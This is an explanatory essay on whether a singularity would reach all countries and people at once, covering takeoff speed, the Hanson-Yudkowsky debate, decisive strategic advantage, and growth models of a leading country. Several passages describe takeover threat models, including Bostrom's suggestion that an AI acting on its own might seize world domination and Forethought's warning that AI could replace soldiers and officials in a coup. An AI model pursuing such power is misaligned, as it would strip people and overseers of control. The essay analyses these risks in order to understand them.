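# Would a singularity reach everyone at once, or unevenly across populations and regions?

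## What it would mean for a singularity to arrive everywhere at once

A technological singularity is a change in the rate of technological and economic progress so large that past trends no longer help predict what comes next. In the version most discussed today, AI systems would take over the work of improving AI, their abilities would improve quickly, and the rest of the economy would then speed up. The change would start in particular places, perhaps in one company or in several countries within the same few months. Its effects could take weeks or decades to reach other people, and some might never feel them.

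An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. An intelligence explosion might not bring about a singularity right away, because it could start and finish inside a few laboratories while the economy outside stayed much the same, at least for a time.

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build successors far more intelligent than humans. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's argument and called the result a "singularity", "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

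Other writers define "singularity" differently, and the definition affects whether it makes sense to ask who a singularity would reach. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, Anders Sandberg (1998) distinguished three senses: a growth curve that goes vertical at a finite date, a curve that steepens and then levels off at a high ceiling, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict anything. He dropped the horizon sense at once. If what lies beyond the horizon is unknowable by definition, there is little point in arguing about who will reach it.

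Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the vertical curve a precise meaning. He considers growth in which an AI system's capability, A, rises at a rate proportional to A^r. Growth is exponential when r is 1, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date when r is above 1. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field expects this literally, and he thinks something would stop the real process before that date. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter by David Wood, describes four other uses of the term, from the disruption of single industries to Ray Kurzweil's transformation of human life as a whole. None of them distinguishes one population from another. Wood's own definition gives the change a decade at most, which is long enough for some countries to go through it well before others.

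Nobody has established that a singularity will happen. Vinge said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, but he allowed that it might never come. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have both said it has already begun. The article adds that AI companies still rely on people to choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

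The fullest recent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They think an explosion is possible, call the evidence mixed, and name four things that could slow it. Each advance tends to take more research effort than the last, experiments need data and compute (the hardware and processing time used to train and run AI systems), some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time. On the first, they cite estimates from three subfields of AI research which suggest that a fully automated research workforce would grow fast enough to overcome the problem. If those estimates are right and nothing else slows progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation,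 fast enough to fit a year of today's progress into about five weeks.

Ord finds that growth toward a vertical line is harder to get than recent economic models imply, because the time each pass through the loop takes would have to fall rapidly toward zero. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also points out that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research, so it is hard to say how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

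### Building, access, adoption and benefit

The word "arrive" covers at least four events. Somebody builds the system. Other people gain access to it, meaning they have permission to use it, have the means to do so, and can afford it. Some of those people adopt it, meaning they use it. And somebody benefits, whether through income, cheaper goods, better health or power over others.

A small invented example shows how far these can separate. Suppose a company in one country builds an AI system that keeps accounts better than any person can, and sells it worldwide for a few dollars a month. A bookkeeper in Lima and another in Lisbon get access on the same morning. The one in Lisbon has tidy digital records and adopts the system that week; the one in Lima spends a year getting clients off paper. For a while both do well out of it. Then their clients notice that they can buy the system themselves,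 both bookkeepers lose most of their trade, and the subscription money goes to shareholders who mostly live where the company is. Everyone could use the system, a good many people did, and the profits went to one country. (The clients gained too, through lower bills, so it would be wrong to say that only the builder's country came out ahead.)

People who never use AI can also benefit from it. A country with no AI industry and hardly any AI users could still import a medicine that AI designed elsewhere, though someone would have to manufacture, ship and administer it. Chan and colleagues contrast viruses with vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to pass through factories and clinics to reach each recipient. So some harms could appear nearly everywhere at once, and the remedies could take much longer.

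AI developers have their own systems before anyone else does. Chan and colleagues note that companies first use these systems internally, and that a great deal of AI research could become automated without outsiders seeing it. If that happened, a launch in every country on the same day would look like simultaneous arrival, even though the developer would already have had the system for some time. Releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published, removes most of the need for permission, but people without suitable hardware still can't run it.

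These separations occur within countries as well as between them. Vinge expected that on the way to a singularity, truly productive work would fall to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", with lasting technological unemployment for others. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton has a similar view of present-day AI. He thinks unemployment could soar along with profits, and that the economic system using the technology would be to blame. On that view, a country could lead the world in building and using AI while many of its citizens got poorer. In a later post, *Re: Incomplete Singularity*, Sandberg (2000) discussed the fear that some people would go ahead while the rest remained behind. He thought this problem would arise in any knowledge economy, with or without a singularity.

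### Why a lag matters more when growth is fast

A lag is the time by which a follower trails the leader in reaching the same level. Suppose that the leader's size (its economic output, say, or the amount of AI labour it can run) doubles at a steady pace, and that the follower traces the same path some fixed time later. At any moment the follower stands where the leader stood one lag ago. Since then the leader has doubled as many times as the doubling time fits into the lag, so:

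leader's size ÷ follower's size = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of 30 years, or growth of about 2.3 per cent a year, a follower one year behind is about 2 per cent smaller than the leader, a difference hardly anyone would notice. The same one-year lag produces a much larger gap when doublings come faster.

| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to a follower one year behind | Lag that would hold the ratio at 1.02 |
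|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.02 | 1 year |
| 1 year | 2 | about 12 days |
| 1 month | 4,096 | about 1 day |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. If lags shrink in proportion to doubling times, the ratio does not change, and a singularity would be no more uneven than ordinary growth. But in a world that doubled every month, the follower would have to match each of the leader's advances within about a day.

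To get 4,096 times ahead, the leader must double twelve times before the follower doubles once, and growth might stop well before that. A burst of three doublings, however fast, can open a gap of at most eight to one between countries that started level, and a follower that later goes through the same burst closes it. If growth is superexponential, with each doubling shorter than the last, the ratio produced by a fixed lag keeps rising for as long as the acceleration continues. The follower still gets everything the leader got, one year late. Measured by the calendar, a singularity that reaches every country within twelve months has arrived nearly everywhere at once. Whether the year matters depends on what the leader can do during it that the follower cannot later undo. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance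 in cyberspace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage.

It also matters which gap people mean. "Exponential change makes differences grow exponentially", as Sandberg put it in 1998, and he backed this up with a small model of N players who grow on their own and also learn from one another. Player n has size Yₙ, which changes at the rate

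Yₙ′ = kYₙ + l(ΣYᵢ − NmYₙ)

where k is the growth a player achieves alone, l the strength of diffusion (the spread of technology and know-how between players), and m the cost of sharing to the one who shares. Subtract one player's equation from another's, and the difference between them turns out to grow at the rate k − lmN. When sharing is nearly free, as it is with information, this is close to k. The advantaged can then help as much as they like and the difference will still widen. Sandberg concluded that differences would probably grow as a singularity approached.

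Sandberg was measuring the differences in absolute terms, though. In the same equations, the total size of all the players grows at k − lmN + lN, which is faster than the differences by lN. So as long as any knowledge flows, each difference shrinks as a share of the total, the ratio between leader and follower drifts toward one, and the lag shortens, even if the absolute gap widens. This result depends on assumptions that a pessimist would reject, chiefly that all players have the same k and that everyone learns equally from everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), replying under the same title, complained that Sandberg was making up functional forms when economists already had suitable growth models.

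Much of the dispute about an uneven singularity depends on whether lags would shrink. Vinge thought that ideas were already spreading faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to percolate into the culture, and by 1993 the lead time seemed to him more like eighteen months. This was a personal impression, and it concerns ideas, which don't need factories. A follower in AI has to learn what the leader did, get enough compute, train its own system and then persuade people to use it. AI could speed up some of that work, but Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, and that a single large training run can take three months or more.

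Where slow steps of this kind also hold back the leader, its doubling time stays long and the ratio stays small. The gap can widen only if the leader's own loop avoids the slow steps while the follower's copying still depends on them. Software improvements might work this way, because a company can put a better AI system back into its own research almost at once, whereas a rival has to wait for a publication, a product, a leak or a discovery of its own. Ord therefore expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. At ten times today's pace, a rival three months behind would lack progress that now takes two and a half years. Chan and colleagues also allow for the opposite outcome, in which diffusion helps preserve checks on the leader's power.

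### The main positions

Four positions recur in the debate. Some are compatible because they concern different stages. For example, someone could believe both that one project will build far better systems than anyone else and that most people will take decades to use them well.

- Local takeoff is a takeoff in which one project or country pulls far ahead of all others. Its defenders expect self-improvement to compound inside the leading project faster than others can copy the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took this side in a long debate with Hanson, calls the alternative a "distributed" intelligence explosion.

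- Global takeoff is a takeoff in which many projects and countries advance together through trade and shared knowledge. Hanson is its best-known defender. On this view some would still do better than others, but no single project would leave the rest of the world economy behind.

- Slow diffusion is a claim about what happens outside the laboratories. Axios gives a short version: even a rapid intelligence explosion could take far longer to change daily life, because companies must redesign their work, governments must develop expertise, and workers must decide when to trust the new systems. Places and firms that managed this sooner would pull ahead, whoever had built the AI.

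- On the fourth position, states and companies decide who gets access. A developer can keep its best system for itself or release it only to chosen customers, and a government can impose an export control, a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Lags would then depend heavily on policy, and could lengthen or shorten overnight.

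## Arguments about whether one project or many would get there first

The dispute over local and global takeoff took shape in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), an exchange that began in late 2008 and runs to some 700 pages of blog posts, comments and later additions. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a jump in ability that takes one AI far beyond everything around it within weeks or hours. Both men expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, and neither claimed to know when. They disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside one machine or across the whole economy.

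### Yudkowsky's case for a single winner

Yudkowsky's argument starts with the returns on self-improvement. People have improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years, but the human brain, which does the improving, has stayed much the same. An AI that can redesign itself would improve its own ability to make improvements, so each gain would make the next one easier to find. Yudkowsky thought this loop would either stall or accelerate sharply. An outcome in between, such as brisk growth that the rest of the world could keep pace with, would require the returns to diminish at just the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

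He also thought that getting from the AI of 2008 to superhuman AI would mostly take better algorithms. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review that checks the debate's predictions against events, quotes his rough estimate that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. A project that found the right algorithms would not need to wait for new hardware.

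The leading project would then keep both its improvements and the further gains that built on them. AI projects in 2008 used very different designs, and a change to one system's source code was of no use to a system built on other code. He argued that even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts the first time they saw an apple, and that from then on their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language".

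The leader also would not need to trade. Human firms buy from one another because none of them can do everything. Yudkowsky expected a system that had rapidly improved itself to soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop, including molecular nanotechnology. It could then use that technology to make whatever it needed.

The conclusion that one project would pull ahead depends on all of these conditions. Without compounding returns, there is no burst of progress. If hardware matters a lot, the leading project has to wait for chips like everyone else. If improvements spread easily, rivals get them too, and if the leader depends on suppliers, they share in its growth.

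### Hanson's replies, and how both sides have fared

Hanson asked his readers to imagine UberTool, a company that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computer tools could speed up the making of computer tools, and who led a skilled team that set out to do this. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need both a few key insights and "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

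Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. The mouse did not make Engelbart much cleverer. This reply looks better now than it did in 2008, because AI models come much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than the mouse did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of research decisions made by people and by Claude. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the models of 2025.

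Hanson next replied that innovations leak to competitors. He listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's inputs narrow the gap, while designs that depend on a few crucial choices and prizes that go to whoever takes them first widen it. He thought leaks had grown over history, and that this explained why farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than earlier transitions. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several of his own, so the two disagreed mostly about how strong each factor would be.

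Hanson predicted leaks between projects better than Yudkowsky, who overestimated how hard it would be to share advances. Hanson expected AI designs to converge as people learned what worked, making sharing easier. Developers did converge on neural networks, and largely on one type, the Transformer. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out, an improvement to the Transformer helps with speech, images and text, and engineers can sometimes merge two related networks by averaging their parameters.

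His conclusion could still be right for another reason. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would have no reason to do this if its methods were useless to rivals. So Hanson was right that insights transfer, but the leader is trying to stop that, and how long gains stay inside one project now depends on how well it keeps its secrets.

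The debate over algorithms and compute has also changed since the review, which supported Hanson's view because modern AI took off when researchers ran old methods on much more hardware. The compute used in training then doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. But algorithms have also improved a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026. They also cite evidence that such improvements work best at large scale, so a brilliant algorithm on a desktop computer might achieve little. Yudkowsky's basement project therefore still looks unlikely, but a project with a big data centre and better algorithms than anyone else looks more plausible.

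Hanson argued that the whole economy would improve itself, because no single agent could do all the work. That describes the present AI industry fairly well, since companies buy their chips and electricity from others and need permission to build. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. No one has been able to test whether a far more capable AI could do without suppliers.

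Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and to expect AI to arrive before computer emulations of scanned human brains, which Hanson thought slightly more likely to come first. The review rates Hanson slightly higher overall. But its scores cover the years before AI could do much AI research, and Yudkowsky's main claim is about what happens after that. The scores count against that claim only to the extent that it rests on assumptions that have failed, and the assumption about compounding returns is still unresolved.

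### Bostrom's argument from timing

Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry without relying on incompatible designs. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he classified takeoffs as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes, hours or days). He compared these durations with the gap between leader and runner-up in past technology races, which was typically between a few months and a few years. For example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union.

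If a takeoff lasts days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome. A project that completed a takeoff alone might have a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to keep rivals from ever catching up.

Comparing the length of a takeoff with the gap between projects is hard to fault, but the result depends on the numbers used. Chan and colleagues' estimate of about a year and a half would be a moderate takeoff, for which Bostrom's argument doesn't settle whether one project or many would get there first. Bostrom also drew his figures for the gap largely from states that developed weapons and rockets in secret. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar designs, which should shorten the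 gap, although it would grow if the leader stopped releasing its best systems.

The step from a large lead in AI to world domination has the least evidence behind it. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would "likely provide a decisive military advantage". Yet the United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom discussed this case and thought that an AI might have fewer scruples and internal disagreements than a human government, and would be readier to take the chance. That seems more plausible for an AI acting on its own than for a company or state that owns one, which would have to persuade a board, a cabinet or an army.

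A country that trails in AI can still retaliate if it keeps nuclear missiles on submarines, unless the leader finds a way to disable all of them. A rival that sees a decisive lead coming might also bargain for a share, steal the system or attack the data centres. These responses would all be harder if the lead were hidden or the takeoff were very short.

A project could shut other people out without ruling the world. Cunningham and colleagues make the more modest claim that developers with small differences in skill could end up with large differences in power. This requires only a feedback loop strong enough to magnify a head start.

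### Software, chips and factories

Who gains depends partly on which feedback loop drives AI progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, separates the parts of AI development that AI could speed up. All three work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | What the leader still needs from others |
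|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and training methods, on existing chips | Very little, once it has a large data centre |
| AI-technology | The above, plus the design of chips and of the machines that make them | Chip factories and their specialist suppliers |
| Full-stack | All of these, plus the number of chips, through more factories, power plants and robots | Minerals, energy, land, construction and manufacturing on a huge scale |

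A software explosion could happen inside one company, using chips it already owned or rented, without selling anything or getting outside help. Making better chips depends on an industry spread over several countries, with crucial firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, each of which could charge for its cooperation or refuse it. A full-stack explosion would need so much of the physical economy that countries with cheap energy or large manufacturing sectors would have something the leader wanted, even without a good AI developer of their own. It would also be slower and impossible to hide, which would give others time to respond.

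Cunningham and colleagues model a core loop that runs from algorithms to AI capability and back to algorithms. They expect the loops that run through economic output, which pays for more compute and data, to be slower. But they point out that "output" can also mean a single firm's revenue. A company with the best AI earns more, buys more chips and improves its AI again. This loop is already running, and it favours the leading company.

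Software on its own may not get very far. If A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T the compute available for training, the same paper gives an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

While algorithm quality A is smaller than compute T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A reaches T, further improvements to algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T² until somebody buys more compute. Under assumptions like these, a software explosion would raise capability quickly up to that ceiling, and a rival with equal compute could reach the same ceiling later. The real relationship is probably less abrupt, but the more it resembles this one, the more the outcome depends on who has the hardware.

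A full-stack explosion could still concentrate power. It would spread bargaining power across more countries than a software explosion would, but most countries have neither advanced factories nor spare energy, and one very large economy might supply nearly everything itself. Davidson's argument that a leading country could outgrow all the others starts from this possibility. One type of explosion can also follow another, so a company that won the software stage could enter the next one with AI systems that were the best engineers in the world.

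### Forethought's warning about concentrated power

MacAskill is also an author of Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. The argument compares growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The amount of AI labour available for research was growing about 25-fold a year, roughly 2.5-fold from additional hardware and 10-fold from running models more efficiently. If this continued until AI labour matched human labour, total research effort would suddenly begin to grow at something like the AI rate. (A 25-fold rise in effort need not mean 25 times as many discoveries, as the authors recognise by expecting slow experiments to hold some fields back.)

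They list extreme concentration of power among the challenges this would bring, including takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. A separate Forethought paper describes how that might happen inside a democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom refuse. In the summary on Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar warn that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems, so that a coup might need only a very small group, or even one person.

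Most of the proposed remedies are steps to take in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries. It also calls for holding company heads and politicians accountable, and for agreeing to share power before anyone knows who will have it. Such an agreement is much easier to reach while several parties still think they might lose.

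Spreading chip factories across more countries gives those countries a say in an AI-technology explosion, but it does little about a software explosion in a data centre that one company already controls. Giving many parties access to AI helps only if it covers developers' best systems, including unreleased ones. A supply chain spread across democracies still leaves out most countries, including many poor democracies with no chip industry.

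### How strong the loop is now

Much of this depends on whether AI already improves AI strongly enough to keep the process going. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress would speed up even if the supply of human researchers and compute stopped growing. In their model it happens when

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

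Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The paper puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing roughly threefold a year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to that score. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to raise effective research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

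At the threshold, each gain leads to another of about the same size. One more point brings 15 per cent more research effort, which makes algorithms about 15 per cent better, and the better algorithms add roughly one more point.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, each point leads to a further gain of only a little more than half a point, so the effect dies away. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, since it comes from people judging their own work.

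One argument that the loop is getting stronger is that 9 per cent is an average. AI hardly helped with research at the start of the period and helped a lot by the end, so the latest points must have been worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues also make this point, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

METR's November study found that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help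 from AI*. It found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

In the same study, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Gains of 15 per cent per point would compound to a doubling over five points, so if the newer model is less than about five points ahead of Mythos 5, the loop appears to have passed the 15 per cent threshold. But the estimate of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews. Research also depends on compute for experiments as well as labour, so a researcher who works 12 times as fast does not produce 12 times the progress.

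Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and that it drops to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. The drop may mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, which would support local takeoff, or that the estimate is fragile. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in such areas, including software and mathematics, than in all areas at once. A company could then get far ahead at writing algorithms without being much better at running a hospital.

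Public results outside the company look less dramatic. METR's August 2026 note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and some acceleration in mathematics, but no large change in the discovery of optimisations, which are closest to what the loop requires. Companies may be keeping optimisations to themselves. Wen's survey of the research literature, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concluded that existing studies do not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

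Anthropic isn't the only company with such a loop. Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI spending rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The blogger therandomarchivist writes, in a piece titled *2027*, that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement). The spending and Brin's remark suggest that several developers are trying to run such a loop, though they don't measure how strong any of the loops are.

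*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows why the number of developers matters, using a reproduction number similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It is the gain that an improvement returns to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Fast progress does not show that a developer has passed 1, because more money or more people can also speed up progress. Developers can also pass 1 together by sharing improvements. Suppose that each of two companies returns 0.6 of any gain to itself and passes on enough to return 0.5 to the other. Neither would sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, and both accelerate. This is a small example of Hanson's collective takeoff. If the sharing stops, both fall back to 0.6. One company can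 accelerate without the other only if its own reproduction number is above 1.

On the rough figures above, no company had clearly done that by the time of METR's study. Outsiders might not notice if one did. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the company's rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos. The faster trend becomes clear when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

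## Growth models of whether a leading country pulls away

A country's companies could build the best AI while its share of the world economy stayed about the same. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson examines what it would take for that share to climb toward 100 per cent. A country that achieved this would have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anybody. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent it and considers only whether it is economically possible. He calls the essay speculative and tentative.

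### Why a larger economy might grow faster

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's today and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can take over both mental and physical work. A country can already spend its output on more machines, but it can't order more workers. With AGI it could, because AI systems and robots would do the work. More output would buy more labour, and the extra labour would produce more output. He represents this with a hyperbolic growth curve:

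Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's size at the start, t is the time since then, and k is the strength of the feedback. The economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.01, t is in years, and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
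| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

In year 50 the larger economy's curve goes vertical, while the smaller economy reaches only 2, the size at which the larger one began. The smaller economy follows the same path with a constant lag of 50 years. Both have the same equation and the same k, so the gap comes entirely from starting size, not from better technology.

Growth would have to become very fast for one country to end up with nearly all economic output. In a footnote, Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If the lag is still 14 years when economies double every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead. Its economy is then 128 times as large and produces over 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output. He thinks doublings could take only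 weeks near the limits of technology.

### Trade, and the need for half the world's output

The calculation so far leaves out trade. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the other countries traded with each other but not with the United States, their bloc would be three times its size and, under Davidson's formula, would grow three times as fast.

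Davidson accepts this objection and adds the condition that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. It could then stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them, which would also let it demand favorable terms if it kept trading. A country with a quarter of world output could not credibly threaten to stop trading, because its share would shrink toward zero if talks broke down. Davidson points out that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

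He still thinks AI could take it past half, and his precedent is Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. A similar eightfold rise, he writes, would put the United States at about 70 per cent. His footnotes show that he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, rather than its 25 per cent share of the total. That ratio is now 1 to 3, so an eightfold rise makes it 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent of world output. The same method takes China from 20 per cent, a ratio of 1 to 4, to two-thirds, a ratio of 8 to 4.

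Multiplying the share and multiplying the ratio give nearly the same result for a country as small as Britain was in 1500, but very different results for the United States. Britain's history can't show that a country starting with a quarter of world output would multiply its ratio in the same way. Britain's rise also took four centuries, much of that time before the industrial revolution. Britain did gain ground as a leader, but it ended the period with about a twelfth of the world's output and never came close to the half that Davidson's argument requires.

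A bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia might already qualify, since Davidson's rounded figures for them add up to 50.5 per cent. Without Australia, the bloc would fall below the threshold.

The condition also assumes that every country gets the growth-accelerating AI at the same time, as Davidson acknowledges. A country that got it first could start well below half and pass it before the others began to accelerate. One commenter on the essay argued that even a country as small as Israel could do this with a six-month lead, provided that the takeoff was very fast and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

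The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and without it the United States would have to rediscover decades of specialised engineering. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year, or every week, it would soon recover. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, in which the leader's output never falls but grows more slowly for a time.

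This answer assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. Suppose instead that the leader has 60 per cent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world has 40 per cent and loses half. Both would be left with 20 per cent of the original world output, and the leader would no longer be ahead. How much each side loses depends on which of them has the specialist firms, so a leader without ASML and the Taiwanese chip factories would be taking a much bigger risk than its share of output suggests.

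### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that followers can copy technology that leaders have to discover. Copying is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades.

In the worked example above, the two economies start out growing at 2 and 1 per cent a year, so copying would have to add one percentage point to the smaller one's growth to keep the ratio from rising. By year 40 it would have to add about 8 points, and by year 49 about 98. In Sandberg's 1998 model, size brought no extra growth, and any steady flow of knowledge was enough to draw the ratio toward one. Under hyperbolic growth, copying has to speed up along with the leader to keep the ratio from rising.

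Other countries might be able to copy a leader's technology. The Forethought essay gives the example of o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The announcement alone, which included a chart of how the model's performance rose with computing time, made similar systems much easier for others to build. Customers who buy access to a model can also collect its answers and train their own systems on them, and anyone who buys a robot or a phone can take it apart to learn how it works.

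A government that wanted to stop technology from spreading abroad would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. When an American firm sells an advanced machine to a German one, both gain. Other German firms can then study the machine, which helps Germany catch up, but the American seller has no reason to weigh that against its profit. Competition between American firms would therefore keep spreading the technology unless the government stepped in.

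Davidson also expects AI to be most valuable when companies combine it with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might direct German workers in a German factory as they built the first self-replicating robots, which would then build the next generation there. Much of the new physical technology would then be in follower countries, although American companies might own it or take most of the profit.

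The commenter who brought up Israel thought copying would be far too slow, because people leak secrets, spy and dismantle products at a human pace. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers might still need months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop once AI systems replaced human researchers, because no human would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. Stopping AI systems from leaking would be much easier than keeping a whole industry of people quiet.

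Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but he thought more technology spread through sales and publications than through spies. He also asked why AI should speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator starts with clues. The two had different followers in mind. Davidson assumed Germany would have powerful AI of its own or buy it from the United States or China, while the commenter assumed it would have none or only systems that were months out of date. Davidson then conceded that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month gap could make copying too slow. He expected followers to get equally good AI once that explosion ran out, perhaps with years of factory building still ahead. The commenter expected the leader to be well into the factory building by then and to have found ways of holding back its rivals.

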